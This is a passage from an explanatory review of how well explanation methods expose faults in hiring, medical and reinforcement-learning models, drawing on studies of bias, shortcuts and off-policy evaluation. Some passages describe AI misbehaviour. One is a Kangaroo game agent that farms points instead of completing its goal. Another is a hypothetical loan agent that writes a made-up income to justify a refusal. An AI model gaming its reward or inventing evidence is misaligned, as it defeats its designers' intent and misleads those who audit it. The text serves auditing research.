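The wording mattered in all eight cases. The name clearly mattered in four, where it accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the gap. The headline figures therefore don't measure the effect of a woman's name alone. The wording effect is closer to Amazon's problem with "executed" and "captured". If real résumés describe women in warmer and less forceful terms, a model that rewards forceful terms will disadvantage women even when their names are hidden.

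The written recommendations differed by gender in ways that looked like stereotyping, but mostly because the models repeated words that the researchers had put in the résumés. Female versions got a larger share of adjectives about warmth, such as "supportive", and male versions got more about assertiveness, such as "strong". When Keita and colleagues removed the added words from both recommendations in each pair, the differences shrank sharply, although DeepSeek's recruiter recommendations kept 70% of the difference in warmth.

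In the second experiment, changing only the name had a significant effect on warmth or assertiveness in one of 16 comparisons, and that effect was the opposite of the stereotype. The same change had clearly raised salary estimates in four cases. An auditor who relied on the recommendations would therefore have noticed the effect of the wording and probably missed the effect of the name. The models wrote the recommendations in response to separate requests, not to explain the salaries, although an employer might easily read them as explanations.

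### Why the two studies point in different directions

Keita and colleagues note that the two results need not conflict, because one study measured interview decisions and the other measured salary estimates, but they did not test this. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) provide the best evidence for this suggestion in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked the same models about both hiring and pay, using the same résumés. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely than men to be hired, and the models tended to rate women as more qualified. Yet all but GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. Across industries, the pay gap was less than 3 cents on the dollar, similar to the gap that Keita and colleagues found.

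In this experiment, Gerszberg and colleagues added only names or pronouns to the résumés, so women can get lower salary estimates even when a résumé has no other gendered wording. Their basic prompt didn't warn about discrimination, so models can prefer to hire women without the warnings in Karvonen and Marks's prompts. However, this experiment used older models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

Differences between models probably explain some of the variation in size, but not the change of direction. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations. Twenty of the models had been through a second stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and respect social norms. All 20 favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. One of the 20, Llama 3.1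 8B, favoured women when choosing whom to hire but favoured men when Keita and colleagues used it to estimate pay.

To find where the preference in hiring came from, Wang and colleagues also compared ten models before and after the second stage of training. This stage made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and increased the penalty for disabled candidates. In the deeper layers of one model, it shifted the contribution of the labels "female" and "Black" towards selection, and that of "disabled" slightly away from it. Before this stage the models hardly responded to qualifications either, so their smaller preferences don't show that they judged candidates more fairly.

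The split may arise because hiring questions resemble the discrimination cases that developers train models to handle carefully, while salary estimates draw on real pay figures, in which men earn more. Gerszberg and colleagues similarly speculate that models overcompensate when they risk giving a biased answer. None of these experiments tests the idea directly.

Prompts also affect bias, though less predictably. When Keita and colleagues told the model to act as a senior expert with fairness training, the salary gap narrowed in seven of 15 comparisons and widened in two. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in a Japanese context, suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description.

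The type of question is the best-supported explanation for the reversal. An employer that tests only interview decisions could therefore conclude that its software favours women, then use the same software to offer them less.

### What a comparison of outcomes leaves open

The hiring-software company Eightfold ran a plain comparison of outcomes in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025). It gave nine language models about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and contact details removed. GPT-4o gave high scores to 68% of both women and men, but to 77% of Asian candidates and only 59% of Native American ones. The ratio between those last two rates, called the adverse impact ratio, is 0.77, below the usual minimum of 0.8. Eightfold's own product had smaller racial gaps, though the company has an obvious interest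 in that result.

These rates can't show what GPT-4o was reacting to. The groups may have differed in experience, and a résumé without a name can still mention a college or a club. A paired-input test that changed only the college could show whether it affected the score. Swapping names and wording separately, as Keita and colleagues did, could show whether hiding names would be enough. With an open model, editing the race direction could test whether several clues affected the decision through the model's representation of race, and might also correct the bias. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that the models' written reasons would be the least useful addition.

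Comparing outcomes can still reveal bias that the other tests miss, because those tests cover only the attributes an investigator thought to vary, while selection rates include the effect of every word in the résumés. If a model had learned to prefer a verb nobody suspected, as Amazon's did, investigators could see from the rates that a group was losing out before they knew which word to test.

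## What have explanations shown about medical predictions and advice?

Medicine is a promising place to use explanations because experts can often recognise a bad reason when they see one. Any doctor would doubt that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, whereas few recruiters could say whether the verb "executed" predicts a good engineer. However, experts can only catch a fault this way if it appears in the explanation.

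### A pneumonia model that treated asthma as a good sign

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.) A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

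The pattern in the data was real, and it arose like this:

1. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.
2. The treatment there worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general.
3. The records therefore linked asthma with survival, and the models learned that asthma lowers risk.
4. A hospital relying on such a model might have sent asthma patients home, without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

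Suppose 20% of asthma patients would die if sent home and 5% die when treated in intensive care. (These two figures are invented, but about 11% of all patients in one of the project's datasets did die.) The model learns only the 5% death rate, so it ranks asthma patients as safer than average, and a hospital that follows it sends home people with a 20% chance of dying.

This effect is in the wrong direction, like that of the Austrian training courses, which appeared to harm people's job prospects. The recorded outcome was also the wrong one to predict, because the hospital needed to know who would die if sent home, but the records showed who had died after whatever treatment they got.

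The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They could have fixed it, for example by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them correct the weight by hand.

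Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalised additive model with a few interactions on 9,847 patients from the same project and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. That gain matched most of the 0.02 advantage that neural networks had once had on these data. The plots showed the asthma effect again, and also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspect that those patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

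Finding the fault did not show how to correct it. Deleting the asthma term treats asthma as irrelevant, when it makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. Raising the term means asking a doctor to estimate how many asthma patients would die without intensive care, since the records contain few such cases. Readers of an explanation also need to know how the hospital recorded its data. The plot for heart rate looked odd because 91% of patients had a rate of 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

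### Hospital markers on chest X-rays

A model that reads X-rays takes in pixels rather than named features, so researchers usually explain its predictions with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that contributed most.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1% of the NIH ones. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ignored the images and rated every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient would have scored 0.861 on the new Mount Sinai and NIH images.

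To use that rule, a network would have to recognise the hospital from the image. The researchers trained a separate network to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from the two sites. Its activation maps, a kind of saliency map, highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because other parts of the image also identified it. The maps divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of these were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

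These maps explained the network that identified hospitals, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia. They showed that a shortcut was available, but not whether the pneumonia network used it. Zech and colleagues tested whether it did by building training sets in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, while varying how those cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
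|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was more common at one training hospital than another, the networks did better at the hospitals they had trained on and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia, but the pattern was the same whichever training hospital had more cases.

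Training at a single hospital might not solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish every inpatient X-ray from every emergency-department X-ray, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41% against 33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

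Several research groups built COVID-19 detectors with an extreme version of the same fault. They trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. When they tested the network on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, its predictive performance fell by half.

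To find the cause, the researchers first made saliency maps by averaging integrated gradients over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19. The researchers then trained a generative model to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image.

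Finally, they edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds much less. One pair isn't enough to tell how large the effect usually is, but the edit confirmed that the markers influenced the network and that the saliency method hadn't highlighted them by accident.

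Testing a network at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray passed through the body, in images from new hospitals. If either was related to infection at both sites, a network could do well in the outside test without detecting disease. Zech and colleagues mention the more dangerous possibility that a network meant to detect a collapsed lung could learn to recognise the chest tube used to treat it. Such a network might pass tests at many hospitals but miss patients who have not yet been treated. A saliency map could reveal this by highlighting the tube.

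### Redrawn photographs of skin lesions

Saliency maps are less useful for skin lesions. If a map highlights a mole, it doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the mole's colour, texture or number of shades, because these all occupy the same pixels. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) instead used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, on telling melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it.

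1. For each classifier, they trained generative models to redraw a photograph in two ways, so that the classifier would call one version benign and the other malignant. The training discouraged changes that did not affect the classifier's output.
2. They discarded pairs that failed to get the intended outputs or contained obvious visual errors.
3. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which, and described the differences in their own words.
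4. The researchers counted how often each difference came up and which version had more of it.

For every classifier, the most common difference was how dark the lesion was. The classifiers usually rated darker lesions as more likely to be malignant, as dermatologists do. But many differences were in the surrounding skin, including its hair, texture and pinkness. Dermatologists don't commonly use these to diagnose melanoma, though some could be indirect clues to a patient's age or sun exposure.

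In photographs taken without a dermatologist's magnifying instrument, the second most common difference was darker surrounding skin. Darker skin accompanied malignant predictions for all five classifiers, most often for one trained only on images of light skin. This suggests how the classifiers might come to perform worse on dark skin, but it does not prove that they respond to skin tone, because the redrawn images could not separate darker skin from dimmer lighting. A response to lighting could still disadvantage patients with dark skin, because manufacturers often design cameras to get the colours of light skin right.

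To check the finding about pinkness, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 real images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images got more benign predictions from one classifier, DeepDerm, and more malignant ones from Scanoma, a smartphone app, as the redrawn pairs had suggested. The evidence for most other attributes is weaker because the researchers couldn't check them in the same way. No tool could reliably add or remove an irregular pigment pattern, for example, without changing anything else. The audit would also have missed patterns that people can't see, because the dermatologists could report only differences that they noticed and could put into words.

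Reasons that look right to an expert do not guarantee accurate predictions. The classifier Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more like melanoma, but other classifiers were more accurate. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on photographs from Stanford's clinics, which were new to all of them.

### Predicting cost when patients needed care

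An accurate explanation of the US health-cost algorithm would not have revealed its label bias. Hospitals used it to choose patients with complex needs for a programme offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

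The algorithm used each patient's age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. Sicker people generally cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year, probably because they had less access to care or less reason to trust it.

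Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one often can't get to a clinic and receives a low score. An accurate explanation of that score might give the patient's low past spending and small number of specialist visits as reasons. A doctor could easily take these as signs of good health.

Several standard checks for bias would have missed the problem as well:

- Black patients' scores were slightly higher on average, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th for white patients. Dividing that gap among the features, as an investigator might do for a lender, would not have shown a disadvantage.
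- Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 18% of those the algorithm automatically selected for the programme. That gives an adverse impact ratio of about 1.6, far above the usual minimum of 0.8.
- The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with how ill patients were. At the cut-off for automatic selection, the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

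The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients just above and just below it were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could make the same replacements in advance, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

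A more realistic test was to train new models on the same hospital's data. When the model predicted total costs, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. The share was 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the predicted outcome from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share, without adding race or any other feature.

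Doctors could correct the scores, since the hospital asked them to consider everyone above the 55th percentile for the programme. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method meant to make this fault easier to find. Before anyone builds the full system, AEquity compares the outcomes it could be trained to predict. On health-care claims data, a sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the total, was enough to identify the least biased of the three outcomes that Obermeyer and colleagues had tried. Someone still has to think of a better outcome and have data on it. Even a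 count of illnesses could underrate how sick people are if they rarely see a doctor, because some of their conditions are undiagnosed.

### Medical advice that changes with the patient's background

Language models can give medical advice without anyone first choosing an outcome for them to predict, such as cost. Researchers have tested this advice by changing a patient's background and keeping the medical details the same, a method similar to the one they used to test hiring decisions.

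In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5, then a new OpenAI model, 500 emergency cases that doctors had checked. They ran each case once without a social label and 32 times with different ones, for a total of 16,500 versions, and asked the same four questions each time, including how urgently the patient needed care. GPT-5's decisions varied with the label at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o, and it seemed worse on several measures. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes an earlier comparison of several models, which this study extended. The results show that a more capable model is not automatically more even-handed, though they may not describe the advice patients get now, because OpenAI has since released newer models.

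The direction of the bias can depend on the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models for bias by sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. One of them, Qwen, more often recommended transferring uninsured patients and judged that women needed less pain medication. Education affected the answers less often than the other characteristics did.

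A changed answer is harder to interpret in medicine than in hiring. A candidate's name should never affect whether they get an interview, but a patient's sex can change which diseases are likely, and a patient without a home may need a different discharge plan. The version without a label helps because it shows what the model recommends when it is given only the medical facts. A doctor still has to decide whether a different recommendation makes medical sense when the label is added.

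Such tests compare recommendations, so they don't show whether a model would mention the patient's background if asked for its reasons. Sometimes the bias is visible in what a model writes. *Same child, different risk*, a study of how language models explain childhood obesity, cites earlier research in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about race and medicine. A doctor could catch a claim like that by reading it, as the pneumonia researchers caught the asthma rule. But a plausible reason for a transfer, such as "needs specialist care", could hide the effect of a patient's insurance, much as plausible reasons hid the effect of names in the hiring tests.

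## How can faulty logic be found in an agent that acts over many steps?

An agent that treats a patient over several days has to deal with the results of its own choices, unlike a model that makes a single prediction from an X-ray. Each dose changes the patient's condition and so affects what the agent should do next. An investigator who looks at one choice by itself may mistake a reasonable step in a plan for an error, or may miss that a sensible-looking step serves the wrong goal. The investigator therefore has to find out what goal the agent is pursuing as well as what information it used.

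Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program gets numerical rewards and learns to choose actions that earn more of them. Three terms describe how they work:

- The reward is the score the agent gets after an action, such as a bonus if the patient survives.
- The policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation.
- The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

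In symbols, the value of action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value.

### Splitting an action's value

Suppose an agent must choose between intravenous fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. It values the drug at 0.62 and fluids at 0.58, so it gives the drug. If its designers built the reward from two parts, one for survival and one for good blood pressure over the next few hours, the agent can learn a separate value for each:

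| Part of the reward | Drug | Fluids | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.50 | 0.53 | −0.03 |
| Short-term blood pressure | 0.12 | 0.05 | +0.07 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.58 | +0.04 |

The agent would have given fluids if survival had been its only goal, but its blood pressure goal changed the choice. A feature attribution might not reveal this, because low blood pressure could be the most important feature under either goal.

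Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents this way in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A single neural network had a separate output for each part of the reward, and the agent added the outputs to compare actions, so the split values show what its choice depended on. But the values are only estimates, and fluids might not actually offer the better chance of survival. The designers also have to choose the parts before training, so an investigator can't split the values of an agent that learned only a total.

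### Summaries of telling moments

Split values explain one choice at a time, and an agent may make thousands. A policy summary shows people how the agent behaves in a few selected situations. One method, HIGHLIGHTS, runs the agent many times and picks the moments when its choice matters most, measured by

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

In the invented case, with only two actions, this is 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04. The summary would probably leave out that moment in favour of one with more at stake, even though blood pressure outweighed survival in the agent's choice there. An investigator looking for a misplaced priority should therefore also examine decisions where the actions have similar values.

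*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested summaries of how agents played the video game Pacman. Some participants saw important moments, and others saw moments that were likely to come up. Some of the summaries also included saliency maps. People who saw the important moments were better at identifying the stronger of two agents and at describing an agent's strategy. The saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, though some evidence suggested that they helped people see what information an agent relied on.

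Septon and colleagues then replaced the saliency maps with split values. They trained agents with different priorities, such as a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. They asked 127 people to work out the driving agents' priorities and 159 to work out the Pacman agents' priorities. Split values helped people in both games, while choosing important moments helped only in Pacman.

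The combination seemed most useful when two priorities were close. For the fast driving agent, people who saw split values at important moments were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for split values at random moments, 26% for important moments alone and 18% for random moments alone. The gap between 55% and 44% could be due to chance. The format may also have affected people's answers, because those with split values saw still images and the others saw videos. Even so, the results suggest that people understand an agent's goals better when they see them directly than when they have to infer them from where it was looking.

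### A Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

In the video game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained neural-network agents that played Pong well. Saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a good player would watch.

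The researchers also built agents whose reasoning people can read. These agents list the objects on the screen, calculate relations between them, such as distances, and choose a move with a decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the height of the agent's paddle with the height of the opponent's, and made little use of the ball's position. The game makes the opponent follow the ball, so the height of the opponent's paddle and the height of the ball had a correlation of 0.996.

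To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both kinds of agent then did no better than random play. The unfamiliar picture might have confused them, so the researchers also tried a version in which the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving after it returned the ball. The agents struggled again. The saliency maps had correctly included the opponent's paddle, but they couldn't show that the agents were using it instead of the ball.

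Deleting the opponent from the readable agent's list of objects and retraining the agent solved the problem. With the opponent gone, the ball was the obvious object to follow in Pong, whereas deleting features had done little for the large credit models, which had many overlapping features.

An agent's score can drop after a game is changed because the new version is harder, even if the agent wasn't relying on a shortcut. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore looked for changes that make games no harder for people, such as stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. Across 17 games, every type of agent they tested did significantly worse overall on the changed versions. In a separate study, 128 people adapted far better. These tests can show that an agent relied on something the change disturbed,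 but identifying it may still require an explanation such as the decision tree.

In the game Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. The readable agent completed the level once the researchers also rewarded it for moving towards the baby. The original agents had pursued their reward logically, so the fault was in the reward itself, much like the label bias in the US health-care algorithm.

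### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. Doctors usually give fluids first. If fluids are not enough, they add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The best balance between the two is still debated, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski's team at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, an agent that recommends doses of both.

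1. The team took the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients with sepsis and divided them into four-hour blocks.
2. They sorted the blocks into 750 patient states and the treatments into 25 actions, made up of five levels of fluids and five of vasopressors.
3. They estimated how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another.
4. They set a reward of +100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying, and calculated the policy with the highest expected reward.

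On this scale, a policy under which 30% of patients die has a value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.

To explain the agent, the team trained other models to predict from a patient's measurements whether the AI Clinician would recommend a drug, then ranked the measurements by importance. They concluded that its decisions relied mainly on sensible clinical factors. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) objected that such a ranking cannot explain any individual dose. The AI Clinician's developers conceded this in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). A ranking also doesn't show whether a higher measurement makes the agent more or less likely to recommend a drug. Blood pressure would rank highly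 even for an agent that dangerously withheld drugs whenever the pressure was low.

Jeter and colleagues found a warning sign in the original results. In most of the 500 versions of the model, a policy of never giving either treatment had a higher estimated value than what the doctors had done. This happened because the team couldn't try out policies on patients, so they estimated each policy's value by giving the most weight to past patients whose doctors had happened to do what the policy recommended.

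Suppose 60 of 100 patients were mildly ill and got no drugs or fluids, and 57 of them survived. The other 40 were severely ill and got treatment, and 24 survived. If a policy's value is the percentage of patients who survive minus the percentage who die, the doctors' policy has a value of 81 − 19 = 62. Only the 60 untreated patients match a policy of never treating, and 95% of them survived, so its estimated value is 95 − 5 = 90. Never treating looks much better than the doctors' policy, although nobody knows how many of the 40 severely ill patients would have survived without treatment.

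Komorowski and colleagues agree that this explains the no-treatment result. They deny that it explains the AI Clinician's result, because their agent recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. That is a good answer to the charge that the agent had just learned to do nothing. However, its estimated benefit still depends on patients whose doctors happened to do what it recommended, and there may have been few of them. By the developers' own count, at most 5% of doctors chose the recommended action in 237 of the 750 states.

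Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the agent and published one patient's chart. The patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, yet the rebuilt agent recommended no treatment. This is weak evidence against the original agent. The rebuilt version used one-hour blocks and data from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Komorowski and colleagues point out that the patient's own doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, so there was probably an unusual reason.

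The four-hour blocks are a more convincing problem. If a patient's blood pressure fell sharply, a doctor gave a vasopressor and the pressure recovered, all within one block, the summary could show normal pressure and a vasopressor. The agent could then learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse, and say the system is far from ready for clinical use.

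The two sides also disagree about what to reward. Jeter and colleagues think an agent rewarded only for survival can't learn how treatment affects blood pressure, so they want short-term rewards too. Komorowski and colleagues reply that trials have found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets, and that improving short-term readings can even reduce survival. The invented agent illustrates this risk, because its blood-pressure reward led it to choose the treatment with the lower survival value. Splitting the values could show how often that happens, but deciding how much blood pressure should count requires medical evidence.

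### The few records that matter most

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, offer a way to check whether a policy's estimated benefit depends on a few unreliable records. One of them, Leo Celi, had also worked on the AI Clinician. They remove one record at a time and measure how much the estimate changes:

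influence of record j = |value without j − value with all records| / |value with all records|

A doctor then reviews any record with an influence above a chosen threshold, such as 5%. If the doctor finds an error, the researchers can correct or remove the record and recalculate the value. When the records contain no similar patient who got the treatment the policy recommends next, the method can reject the estimate without a doctor's review.

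The researchers tested the method on a different policy, for treating intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The method flagged six of the 6,863 recorded treatment steps. One, which changed the estimate by 29%, showed a sharp, untreated fall in blood pressure in a patient who was otherwise stable and alert. An intensive-care doctor judged that it was probably a measurement error or a harmless dip. Another showed a patient getting worse but receiving treatment only at the next step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the researchers corrected these two records, neither was influential enough to be flagged.

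This is a good use of a doctor's time, but it can miss a fault spread over many records. In the example of 100 patients, removing one of the three untreated patients who died raises the no-treatment policy's value from 90 to 93.2, an influence of 3.6%. Removing a survivor changes it even less, so no record reaches the 5% threshold even though the estimate is misleading.

### Records of what language-model agents did

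Agents built on language models now search databases, run programs and fill in forms. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that summaries of telling moments work best for visual tasks and not for personal assistants, so they are less suitable for these agents. But these agents usually leave a log of what they did and what resulted, called an execution trace.

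*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that feature attributions gave stable rankings for single predictions but could not reliably diagnose failures in an agent's run. Checking the run's log against a list of possible faults worked better. Inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. That doesn't prove it caused the failures, since an agent may lose track because a task is already going badly.

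*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti et al., 2026) turns a log into an explanation by comparing what the agent acted on with the evidence it had.

1. They put the log into a standard form that separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
2. They divide the user's request into requirements that can each be checked.
3. At each step, a language model judges whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, and whether the agent's own notes or outside results support that. Every positive judgement must point to a place in the log.
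4. A fixed set of rules labels any mismatch, and a language model writes a plain account of the run.

Suppose an agent has to confirm a loan applicant's income before deciding. The payroll database returns an error, and the agent refuses the loan for low income anyway. The method would report that the agent treated income as settled without evidence. But if the agent had first written a note giving a made-up income, the method could count the note as internal evidence and label the step "self grounded" rather than a mismatch. Finding faulty reasoning therefore also requires checking the "self grounded" steps.

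In tests on two sets of tasks, people and language models rated these accounts more faithful and complete than those from a model simply asked to explain the log. The method still relies on a language model to find the evidence, and Vineis and colleagues cite 2025 research showing that leading models were unreliable at diagnosing failures in logs. They also don't claim that the method checks whether the agent's final answer is correct.

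An agent's log might look faultless even if a loan applicant's name affected the decision. A paired-input test that changes only the name could reveal the effect, especially if the investigator compares the logs as well as the decisions. If the agent approved both loans but searched for past debts under only one of the names, only the logs would reveal the difference in treatment.

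## Do explanations find faults that nobody was looking for?

A paired-input test can reveal the effect of a loan applicant's name only if someone thinks to change the name. Explanations seem to offer more, because they show what a decision depended on whether or not anyone suspected it. They have sometimes revealed surprising faults. LIME's list of words exposed the message headers that Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier had learned from, and a readable model exposed the pattern that made asthma look like protection against dying of pneumonia. But these examples can't show how often explanations miss a fault, because undiscovered faults don't get reported.

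Researchers measure this by deliberately giving a model a fault. They add a meaningless signal to some of the training data, confirm that the model has come to rely on it, and check whether an explanation reveals it.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the images. The researchers wanted to know whether explanations would alert her to this.

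They trained neural networks on hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, on knee X-rays and on photographs of dogs sorted by breed. In each faulty network they planted one of three signals: a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The signal appeared only in images of one class. For example, every hand X-ray of a child just before puberty might carry the tag "MGH". To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved into the signal's class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% moved, and clean if fewer than 10% moved whichever signal was added.

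They scored saliency maps by how closely one map resembled another. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is strong. There were three measures:

- Known fault: the faulty network reads a tagged image. Its map should resemble an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so a high score is good.
- Unknown fault: the faulty and clean networks read the same ordinary image. If their maps look alike, nothing will alert the engineer, so a high score is bad.
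- False alarm: the clean network reads a tagged image. If its map resembles the ideal map for the faulty network, the engineer will suspect a fault that isn't there, so a high score is bad.

The table shows the results for the tag. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network. Two other gradient methods scored similarly to integrated gradients.

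| Images | Method | Known fault | Unknown fault | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

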